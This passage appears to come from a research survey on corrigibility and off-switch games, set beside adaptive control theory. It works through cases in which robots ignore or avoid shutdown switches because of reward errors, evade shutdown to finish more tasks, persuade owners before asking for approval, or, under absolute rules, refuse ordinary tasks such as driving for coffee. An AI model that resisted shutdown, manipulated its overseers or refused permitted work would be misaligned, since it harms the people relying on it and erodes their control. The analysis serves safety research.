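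Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, found the corresponding result for feedback. Their controller has a finite list of possible parameter values and a control law for each. At every step it picks the value that best fits the data so far and applies the matching law. The estimate converges to a value that correctly predicts the plant's behaviour under the law in use, but this need not be the true value. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied optimal learners who discount future rewards. They proved that under broad conditions the learner's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in only some problems.

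Recent work suggests that incomplete learning is common. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a decision-maker who chooses $x$, observes $y = \alpha + \beta x + \text{noise}$ and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a firm chooses its advertising effort $x$ to maximise sales $y$ minus a cost of $x^2/2$, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10. If the firm believes that $\alpha = 26$ and $\beta = 8$, it chooses $x = 8$ and expects sales of $26 + 64 = 90$. Actual sales also average $10 + 80 = 90$. The firm overestimates how much it would sell without advertising, and it earns an average of 58 per period instead of the 60 it would earn at $x = 10$.

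The firm can learn the slope only by varying its effort. But as its belief settles, so does its effort, and each small revision produces even less new information. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a decision-maker whose actions respond smoothly to its beliefs almost always ends up with the wrong slope. Rules that hold the outcome at a fixed target, as in minimum-variance control, are an exception.

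The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), extends the result to decision-makers who experiment optimally, for every discount factor below one. Once the belief is narrow enough, the decision-maker stops experimenting because further experiments are worth too little. The result assumes that all information comes from the decision-maker's own actions, so outside data could change it.

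These learners are wrong about the slope, but their uncertainty about it never shrinks to zero. Kaji and colleagues point out that a rational decision-maker may knowingly choose a strategy that will not reveal the truth. False certainty arises with a certainty-equivalent controller, which ignores the remaining uncertainty. A robot with a well-calibrated belief would know roughly how often it made mistakes, even if it didn't know which decisions were wrong.

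### Questions that are not worth asking

In the earlier example, the off-switch robot's belief about $U$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so asking a rational human raises its expected payoff by only 0.004. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.01, the robot acts without asking. It then does harm in 2.3% of cases, and the average loss in those cases is 0.19.

If the same decision came up at least three times with the same $U$, asking once would be worthwhile. If each decision instead concerns a new pile of papers with its own value, the robot never asks. Over 1,000 piles it does harm about 23 times, with a total loss of about 4.2. Asking about every pile would have meant a loss of 10, so the owner is better off without the questions, provided the robot's belief is accurate.

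Now suppose the belief is too narrow, and the true standard deviation is 2. The robot harms its owner with 31% of the piles, and loses about 396 in total by not asking. If it asked, it would soon discover its mistake, because she would refuse about six times in 20 answers, and it expects at most one refusal. But it doesn't ask, because under its narrow belief her answers are worth less than 0.01 each. It never observes the reward either, so nothing else reveals the error. A wrong model can therefore cause incomplete learning by making useful evidence look worthless.

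### A mistake in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot may ignore its off switch because of a single programming error. The human in Carey's games knows the value of a parameter $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow her advice. One action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to her, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and $-50$ if $\theta = 1$. The alternative is always worth 1.

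There is a 10% chance that the programmers have got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the robot takes the action whatever it believes about $\theta$ and whatever she recommends. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta = 1$, she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. Even if the other 95% of cases go as well as possible, the total is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 2.5 = -1.05$.

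An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot assumes the human nearly always recommends the best action, but its faulty reward function ranks continuing above shutting down for both values of $\theta$. It therefore treats a shutdown order as one of the human's rare mistakes. Such a mistake is equally likely for either value, so the order doesn't change the robot's belief about $\theta$.

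Carey then tries several repairs:

| Arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Best expected payoff for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot may ignore the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The robot must obey the switch | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids that place | Negative |
| Shutdown earns it a large reward | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | 0 |
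| Shutdown earns it what it expected from continuing, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| The same, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | Negative |

The last two rows use a simple form of the utility indifference that Armstrong proposed. Whether it works here depends on a trivial gain or loss, such as what the robot could gain by using the switch's parts for something else.

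These failures don't contradict the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli, which assume that the robot's belief is accurate. Carey chose numbers that make one mistake outweigh all the gains, so the examples show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. Any design, including a robot that must obey its switch, can also fail if someone implements it wrongly, but a switch is much easier to check than a prior over everything people might care about.

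Carey gives another example, against the remedy of Milli and colleagues. In that remedy, a robot first obeys a series of orders and checks whether its model would have predicted them. Suppose the human always chooses a good action, but the robot's software records that action and a bad one under the same label. The robot predicts her choices perfectly and passes the check. It then starts acting on its own and performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently while its records still matched her choices perfectly.

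Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the system should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within an assistance game but does not construct one.

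### When "no" does not mean "switch off"

The robot can also misunderstand an instruction that has two meanings. The basic off-switch game has only one decision, so rejecting the plan and switching off the robot have the same result. Suppose instead that the game has 100 rounds. The robot offers to throw out a pile of papers, and the owner tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that she wants to keep the pile. But if it shut down, it would lose 99 chances to suggest something else, so it waits for the next round and offers to dust the shelves.

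This is a mild failure, since the robot does not carry out the plan she rejected. It would be more serious if she wanted the robot off because its battery was overheating and the robot's model left out that possibility. A third answer, "wait", would help, because she could use it to reject one plan and use "shut down" to mean that nothing the robot might do is worth leaving it on. But if the robot suspects that she sometimes says "shut down" when she means "wait", it again has a reason to stay on.

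If the robot asked often, misunderstandings would do less damage because its user could judge one small step at a time. But a robot that asks before rinsing each plate is hardly useful, so it would need to skip some questions.

### A builder that nobody can redirect

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which the human acts perfectly and still can't correct the robot. They call a robot "corrigible" if the human can redirect it to another goal. Their game has no off switch, so the result does not show whether the robot would accept being shut down.

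A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

The robot uses inverse optimal control, a standard method that infers a person's goal by assuming that she acts as she would if she were working alone. Let $b$ be its initial belief in the low shape. If she wants the low shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is equally good, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. When she chooses the side, Bayes' rule gives

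$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With one move, she can raise the robot's belief in the low shape to at most $2b/(1+b)$. If $b = 0.2$, that is only 1/3, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, and it completes the tall shape by putting its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and still completes the tall shape. She can get the low shape only if $2b/(1+b)$ is at least 1/2, which requires $b$ to be at least 1/3. If the robot's initial belief in the tall shape is more than 2/3, it will build that shape whichever move she makes.

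Assuming that she is more rational doesn't raise the ceiling, because even a perfectly rational person who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer one position over the other. Choosing the side therefore remains weak evidence. However, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude other moves, such as placing a block far away, from their analysis. They note that a robot seeing such a move would typically lose confidence in its understanding and do nothing. In practice, she might therefore be able to stop the robot even if she couldn't redirect it.

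Their remedy is for the robot to assume that she chooses her move with its response in mind. It first imagines a naive robot that uses the standard method and sometimes picks the worse response. It then works out what she would do if she were dealing with that naive robot. Take $b = 0.2$ and set the naive robot's rationality parameter to 1. It puts its block at the side 34% of the time after she chooses the side, and on top 12% of the time after she chooses the top. Each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each misplaced block −1, so her expected rewards are:

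| What she wants | She chooses the side | She chooses the top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She therefore chooses the side if she wants the low shape and the top if she wants the tall one. The real robot expects this and treats her move as a signal. If she is fully rational, one move is enough to make it certain of her goal, whatever its initial belief.

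The method requires each possible goal to have its own signal, and sending that signal must not lower the reward the pair can achieve. Both conditions hold here, since a person who wants the tall shape loses nothing by always choosing the top. When both hold, one round of this reasoning gives the best joint plan, and computing it is about as easy as planning with a known goal. The guarantee doesn't apply in a game where one move is the best signal for two goals.

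She must also behave as the robot expects. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she wants the tall shape, but she doesn't know about the signals and acts as though she were alone. When she wants the tall shape, she then chooses the side half the time, and the new robot responds by confidently building the low one. It gets the wrong shape in 40% of cases, while the standard robot, which always builds the tall shape here, is wrong in only 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that their approach may be sensitive to assumptions about the human, but reply that it still gives her more control over the result. That is an advantage once she has learned the signals, but it may not help someone using the robot for the first time.

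### What control theory can repair

Control theory has several remedies for incomplete learning when the model is correct. The best known is persistent excitation, which means varying the inputs enough to keep identifying the parameters. Prior knowledge can also help. If the controller in the first example knew that $b = 1$, the data would also determine $a$.

Another remedy is to favour models that predict a lower cost. In the first example, the false model predicted a minimum average cost of 1.667, when the true minimum was 1.618. In a trap of this kind, the predicted minimum is never below the true one, because the false model correctly predicts the cost of the gain in use, and that gain is optimal under the model. Favouring models with lower predicted costs therefore pushes the controller out of the trap. If the controller goes too far and adopts a model whose predicted cost is too low,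 the data will contradict that model.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reports that estimates in this type of problem can converge to false values with positive probability, and that Campi and Kumar addressed this in the 1990s by adding a bias term to the cost. The exploration bonus in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* is optimistic in the same sense, since with high probability it keeps each controller's estimated cost from exceeding its true cost.

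Optimism does not carry over well to the off-switch game. An overly optimistic controller can see that the plant is not behaving as its model predicted, but a robot that is too optimistic about $U$ acts without ever observing the reward that would reveal its error. Optimism would also give the robot less reason to ask the human.

Keskin and Zeevi suggest limiting how much past data the learner uses, a remedy that might carry over better. They prove that this can let a certainty-equivalent controller avoid incomplete learning without deliberate experiments. If a robot similarly discarded its owner's old answers, its uncertainty would grow. In the example where questions cost 0.01, it would start asking again once the standard deviation of its belief had risen from 0.5 to about 0.58. Changes in the owner's tastes would not necessarily make it ask again. Keskin and Zeevi show that fluctuations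 in the unknown parameter do not reliably restart learning, although a fast enough drift away from the uninformative point does.

None of these remedies corrects a wrong model. Suppose a busy owner needs her old journals, but approves 70% of the robot's requests to throw them out because she isn't really listening. The robot starts 70% sure the journals are rubbish and assumes she answers wrongly 10% of the time. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that they are rubbish by nine, and each "no" divides them by nine. After seven approvals and three refusals, the odds have grown by a factor of $9^4 = 6{,}561$, and the robot is more than 99.99% sure the journals are rubbish. Another ten answers in the same proportions would multiply the odds by 6,561 again.

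A robot with the right model would draw the opposite conclusion from the same answers. If it knew that she approves every request to discard rubbish and 70% of requests to discard things she needs, her first "no" would prove that she needs the journals.

The robot with the wrong model has only two hypotheses, which predict approval rates of 90% and 10%. The true rate of 70% is closer to 90%, so more data makes the robot more certain of that hypothesis. In general, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model tends to settle on whichever of its hypotheses best fits the data its actions produce. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which even an arbitrarily small error in the model causes a sudden change in the learner's long-run belief.

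Robust control helps only if the truth lies within the range the designer specified, but the designer can also test whether the robot's favoured model fits the owner's answers. In 100 answers, the busy owner would refuse about 30 times, whereas the model predicts about 10 refusals, with a standard deviation of 3. A discrepancy that large should lead the designer to reject the model, even though Bayes' rule has made the robot almost certain of it.

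Such a test works only if the error affects something the robot records. In Carey's example with the two confused actions, the robot's predictions are perfect and its records contain no trace of the mistake. More data of the same kind would never reveal the error, so someone would have to look at what the robot was doing.

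## Can designers keep a robot uncertain, and at what cost?

A robot normally becomes less uncertain as it learns, so designers who rely on its uncertainty must keep renewing it or give the robot another reason to defer. They could overstate the robot's uncertainty, have it assume that people's preferences change, or force it to keep asking questions. They could also rank deference above the task, so that the robot defers whatever it believes. Control engineers use a version of each of these remedies and have run into many of their drawbacks.

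### Overstating the uncertainty

Designers can adjust a robot's uncertainty only if the robot represents it. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utility from 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that used any of three probabilistic methods sometimes deferred, and the choice of method made little difference.

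Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who must decide how much uncertainty to build into a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows from market research how $U$ varies among them, and each customer will give the robot a noisy estimate of her own $U$. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to treat these estimates as noisier than they are. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer. But the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, the belief Bayes' rule gives for the true noise level. The more actions the robot had to choose from, the more value the designer gave up for a given incentive to defer.

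A small example shows why the number of actions matters. Suppose the value of each available action is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot has a clue about each action, equal to its value plus noise of variance 1. It proposes one action to a rational owner, who allows it or stops it. In the extreme case, the designer programs the robot to treat the clues as worthless, and it picks at random:

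| Actions available | Expected value if the robot uses the clues | Expected value if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.40 |

With ten actions, ignoring the clues raises the average deference incentive from 0.03 to 0.40 but loses almost two-thirds of the value, because the owner can veto a bad proposal but can't choose a good action that the robot didn't propose.

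If the owner makes mistakes, overstating the uncertainty is harmful even with a single action. For example, if the correct belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the robot should act alone. If the designer sets the standard deviation to 2, the robot defers instead and loses about 0.05 per decision.

A cautious controller also does best with the correct variance. In the earlier example, with an output of 1, an estimated gain of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the cautious input of −1 had an expected cost of 1.5. If an engineer enters a variance of 1, the input shrinks to −0.4 and the expected cost rises to 1.68. If the engineer enters 0, the input grows to −2 and the expected cost rises to 2. Overstating the uncertainty makes the controller use smaller inputs and therefore learn less, whereas it makes the off-switch robot ask more.

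A capable robot might also discover that its designer exaggerated its uncertainty. If its belief implies that 31% of its proposals are harmful but a reliable owner vetoes only 2%, the robot has evidence that the belief is wrong. To keep the robot uncertain, the designer would have to stop it from learning from the owner's decisions, which would also stop it from correcting real errors.

More uncertainty also gives the robot more reason to investigate on its own, and overstating that uncertainty doesn't stop the robot from using its other sources of information.

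### Assuming that preferences drift

Engineers often control systems that change as they wear or heat up. They build their estimators on the assumption that the parameters keep changing, so the uncertainty never falls to zero. A designer could build the same assumption about the owner's preferences into a robot.

Suppose that $U$ changes between periods by a random amount with mean 0 and variance $q$. In each period the owner gives the robot an estimate of $U$ with noise variance $r$. If the robot's variance just before an estimate is $P$, the estimate reduces it to $Pr/(P+r)$, and the drift then adds $q$. The variance settles where these two effects balance:

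$$P = \frac{Pr}{P+r} + q.$$

Multiplying out gives $P^2 = qP + qr$, and so

$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2+4qr}}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.25$ and $r = 1$, the variance settles at 0.64, a standard deviation of 0.80. If the mean is 1 and the human errs at a constant rate, the robot defers as long as that rate is below about 3.7%. Without drift, this tolerance shrinks towards zero as estimates accumulate. With drift it has a floor, whose height depends heavily on how fast the preferences move:

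| Drift variance $q$ | Standard deviation before each estimate | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.009% |

The floor is also much lower for actions that look clearly good. With $q = 0.25$ and a mean of 3 instead of 1, the robot tolerates only about six errors in a million decisions.

These figures assume that an estimate arrives in every period. Suppose instead that the robot hears from its owner only when it defers, that she errs 5% of the time, and that the standard deviation of its belief has fallen to 0.25. It then acts alone until three periods of drift have restored enough uncertainty to make deferring worthwhile, so the owner supervises it only intermittently. The robot starts asking again because of the same drift that can make a cautious controller turn off.

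The remedy works only if the robot assumes that preferences drift. Suppose that $q$ is 0.25 but the robot assumes that preferences never change. After 100 estimates, it is confident in a badly outdated estimate of $U$. It puts its standard deviation for $U$ at 0.1, although the change in $U$ over that time has a standard deviation of 5.

The opposite mistake, assuming drift when $U$ is constant, is milder. A robot that assumes $q = 0.25$ keeps discounting old estimates that are still valid, so the variance of its error stays at about 0.24, when 100 estimates could have reduced it to 0.01. Falsely assuming drift is therefore another way to overstate the uncertainty, and a robot that could measure the drift would eventually reject the assumption.

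People's preferences do change, and a robot may be able to influence how. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to this case. Its model uses a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where both $\theta$ and the robot's influence on it can change over time, so two versions of the same person can evaluate the same event differently. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

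For example, suppose a plan is worth −1 to the owner today. Persuading her would lower the payoff by 0.5 but change her tastes so that the plan was worth 3. Together, the persuasion and the plan are worth 2.5 by her later tastes but −1.5 by her present ones. If her present tastes are the standard, the robot should leave her alone. Her veto doesn't protect her if the robot persuades her before it asks, because even a perfectly rational owner will then say yes.

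Control engineers rarely face this difficulty. If an input changes how a furnace responds, the target temperature stays the same, so the engineer can judge the change by whether it helps reach that target.

### Persistent excitation and forgetting

A designer could also force the robot to keep collecting evidence. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, give the standard condition for data that keep identifying a plant. Their measurements are $y_k = \phi_k\theta$, where $\theta$ lists the unknown parameters and the regressor $\phi_k$ contains the known quantities that multiply them. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for every starting time $j$,

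$$\alpha I \le \sum_{i=j}^{j+N} \phi_i^\top\phi_i \le \beta I.$$

The lower bound requires every window of data to contain some information about every combination of the parameters. The controller that got stuck with the feedback $u = -0.5x$ did not meet this requirement, because no window could separate $a$ from $b$. A sine wave is varied enough to identify two parameters, and white noise can identify any number. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, engineers typically supply the variation through the command signal that the plant is meant to follow.

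Excitation alone does not keep a learner uncertain. If the parameters are constant and the estimator gives all its data equal weight, varied data drive its variance to zero. Engineers therefore add a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which gives an observation from $k$ steps ago a weight of $\lambda^k$. The inverse of the variance measures how much information the estimator has, and it changes according to

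$$P_{k+1}^{-1} = \lambda P_k^{-1} + \phi_k^\top\phi_k.$$

At each step the estimator loses a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its old information and gains whatever the new observation contains. Excitation and forgetting work properly only in combination:

| | Persistently exciting data | Data that leave some combination of parameters untested |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | Uncertainty falls to zero | Uncertainty about that combination stops falling |
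| Forgetting | Uncertainty stays between fixed limits | Uncertainty about that combination grows without limit |

For a single parameter with $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\phi = 1$ at every step, the variance settles at 0.01. If the data then stop being informative ($\phi = 0$), the variance doubles every 69 steps and reaches about 230 after 1,000 steps. The next informative reading moves the estimate by 99.6% of the forecast error, compared with 1% before the quiet period, so one noisy reading replaces almost everything the estimator had learned.

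This growth, called windup, can lead to bursting. When an adaptive controller holds a plant steady for a long time, the data no longer determine the parameters. The estimates drift until the controller that relies on them makes the plant unstable. The plant then oscillates violently, which produces informative data, and the estimates recover until the next burst.

Engineers can prevent the windup by restricting forgetting to the combinations of parameters about which new information is arriving, as Goel and colleagues do. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) presents another method designed to prevent windup while still learning quickly. Goel and colleagues report that without such changes, performance can be extremely sensitive to $\lambda$, and that engineers usually find a suitable value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

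Forgetting only where new information arrives is the safest method for a plant, but it may be the wrong one for deference. Suppose an owner comments on her desk every day but last mentioned her attic ten years ago. A robot using this method stays as confident about the attic as it was then. Ordinary forgetting makes the robot unsure about the attic again, so it asks before clearing it. But a robot with ordinary forgetting might also respond to one irritable remark about the attic by discarding everything it knew about her wishes there.

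A robot that maximises its expected payoff wouldn't choose to experiment forever. In *Dual adaptive model predictive control*, Heirung, Ydstie and Foss build a controller whose cost function includes the uncertainty that would remain after each planned input. The controller probes at first and learns the parameters quickly, but its probing vanishes as the estimates become accurate, so its input is not persistently exciting. They argue that adding excitation to an otherwise optimal input does not generally give the best performance. A designer who wants the robot to keep asking questions must therefore constrain its actions to require this.

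### Constant experiments on a person

The off-switch robot never observes the reward, so it would learn nothing just by throwing out piles of paper at random. To learn, it has to ask the human questions or run tests that provoke a reaction.

A few compulsory questions can prevent a much larger loss than they cause. The robot whose belief about $U$ was too narrow never asked about its 1,000 piles and lost about 396. If the designer makes it ask about one pile in 50, the 20 answers will expose its error, and the questions will lower the payoff by only 0.2, or 0.01 each. Someone other than the robot should choose the piles, perhaps at random, because a robot that sees no value in asking would use its quota on the questions that interfered least with its plans.

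However, people are less reliable than sensors when tested repeatedly. An owner who answers dozens of questions a day may stop paying attention to them, like the owner who kept approving the disposal of her journals.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if deferring carries any communication penalty, a robot that is certain of a person's utility will avoid her supervision even if she never errs. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages. But questions take up people's time, and a robot that ignored this would have no reason to ask sparingly.

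A robot that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask better ones. Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules for choosing what to propose, including a "corporate" rule that picks the proposal the person is most likely to accept. If the robot knows her utility and she never errs, she will accept any improvement on what she has now, so the rule doesn't favor offering the best one first. They note that it leads to many messages over repeated interactions.

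Tests that provoke a reaction are more troubling. Engineers may disturb a system every few minutes to see how it responds, but few people would accept a robot that regularly threatened to throw out their notes to check that they still wanted the notes. Such tests could also change the preferences the robot was trying to measure.

### Ranking deference above the task

The fourth remedy removes the dependence on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate utilities, in order of importance:

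| Utility | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $U_1$: deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| $U_2$: switch access | A penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works |
| $U_3$: truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$: caution | A penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved |
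| $U_5$: task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, whose weights decrease down the list and satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest caution penalty for an irreversible step.

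Waiting instead of acting raises the deference term by $2\alpha_1$. The assistant could lose at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ on truthfulness, caution and the task, and the first condition makes this loss smaller than $2\alpha_1$. Suppose $B = 10$, $|c_{\min}| = 0.5$ and the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are 300, 130, 120, 100 and 1. Waiting then gains 600 and loses at most 360, so the assistant waits whatever it believes about the task. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-step game waits for the human, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible side effects. Subject to those requirements, such a policy does the task as well as possible.

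In the File Deletion Game, the best plan without communication was to run legacy code without asking, but this assistant would always ask. If it could tell the human the type of code, the task term would give it a reason to do so, and the average payoff would rise from 1 to 2. Nayebi points out that the result holds no matter what each player knows or how often the human errs.

That independence also makes the assistant defer when it shouldn't. It would offer the toddler in the autonomous car an off switch. It would ask the hoarder about every pile and earn 0.84 on average instead of 1. Nayebi proves that deferring in this way and benefiting the human are logically independent. The theorem guarantees that the human gets at least zero on average by also assuming that she always stops an action she expects to be worse than shutdown and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

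The utilities must also be accurate. For an assistant that learns them from data, Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation by a multiple of the errors in the learned utility and in the assistant's planning. With the weights above and an error of 0.1 in each, the bound is 2.3% for a single decision. But the utility error is measured as the largest error across all possible histories, and the total utility here runs into the hundreds. An assistant that misjudged deference in one rare situation could have an error above 0.1, much like Carey's robot with the wrong sign.

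The guarantee for many steps is much weaker than it looks. The printed theorem requires each of three safety margins to be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. One of the margins is always below $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. The theorem can therefore apply only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1, which means the assistant values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Larger weights don't help, because they raise both sides of the inequality. The accompanying guarantee of benefit to the human requires the worst expected task payoff to be at least $B$, which is also the highest possible payoff.

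Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite the assistant. No algorithm can decide, for every possible assistant and environment, whether the assistant will ever violate the rules. In the proof, an assistant misbehaves exactly when some computer program halts, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Adaptive control has similar priorities. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, researchers mostly designed controllers to be stable first, then tried to learn the parameters, and left optimisation until last. They gave up some performance because finding the fully optimal controller was intractable.

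### Absolute priority for shutdown

Any finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction can be outweighed by the value of enough tasks. Suppose the bonus is 50 and each task is worth up to 10. A robot that could evade shutdown and finish six more tasks worth 10 each would gain 60 and lose only 50, so it would evade. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers tasks only to break ties. An infinite bonus would not work, because adding infinity to two different task values makes them impossible to compare.

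They advise designers to build in the top layer instead of having the robot learn it from people's choices. If the training data don't record whether the person wanted the robot off, the robot learns whichever preference was more common. It then tries either to prevent shutdown in general or to cause it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why agents might treat human override as a cost, discusses AI researcher Paul Christiano's more optimistic proposal that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training might make deference stable.

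Giving a rule absolute priority causes problems when a small risk of breaking it is unavoidable. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot might refuse to fetch a coffee by car. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a robot that put obedience first might still devote all its effort to making its switch very slightly more reliable.

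Thorstad would let the required behaviour depend on the circumstances, and drops the usual rule against causing a shutdown request. An agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage such a request. Nayebi's assistant, by contrast, incurs a penalty for switching itself off even in that situation.

### Letting people decline to choose

Some apparent human errors may come from how designers ask people for their preferences. Companies that train language models on human preferences generally make people pick the better of two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utilities that she can't always trade off against each other. If she has to choose, she may weigh the two differently each time and contradict herself. She would then look error-prone to a robot that assumes she has only one utility.

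Suppose throwing out a box of old letters is worth 3 to the owner in tidiness and −2 in memories. When she is asked, the weight she gives tidiness varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and memories get the rest. She approves whenever the weight on tidiness is above 0.4, which happens 84% of the time. A robot certain of her average weight calculates that throwing the letters out is worth 0.5 and counts her refusals, the other 16% of her answers, as mistakes. For this robot $\Delta = -0.16 \times 0.5 = -0.08$, so it throws the letters out without asking.

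If the person can say that options are incomparable, the robot can learn both of her utilities and compare options on each. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational, no alternative to deferring is then better on both utilities, even when the robot is certain of them. They also expect the robot to stay uncertain for longer and defer more often, because two utilities are harder to learn than one.

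This removes only the errors that forced choices create. If one option is better on both counts and the person sometimes picks the other by mistake, a robot that is certain of her utilities still prefers to bypass her. For incomparable options, the result shows only that deferring is no worse than acting. Throwing out the letters is also no worse than deferring about them, since it makes the room tidier. Benavoli and colleagues protect the letters by having the robot take no action when it can't rank its options, a default that the designer has to supply.
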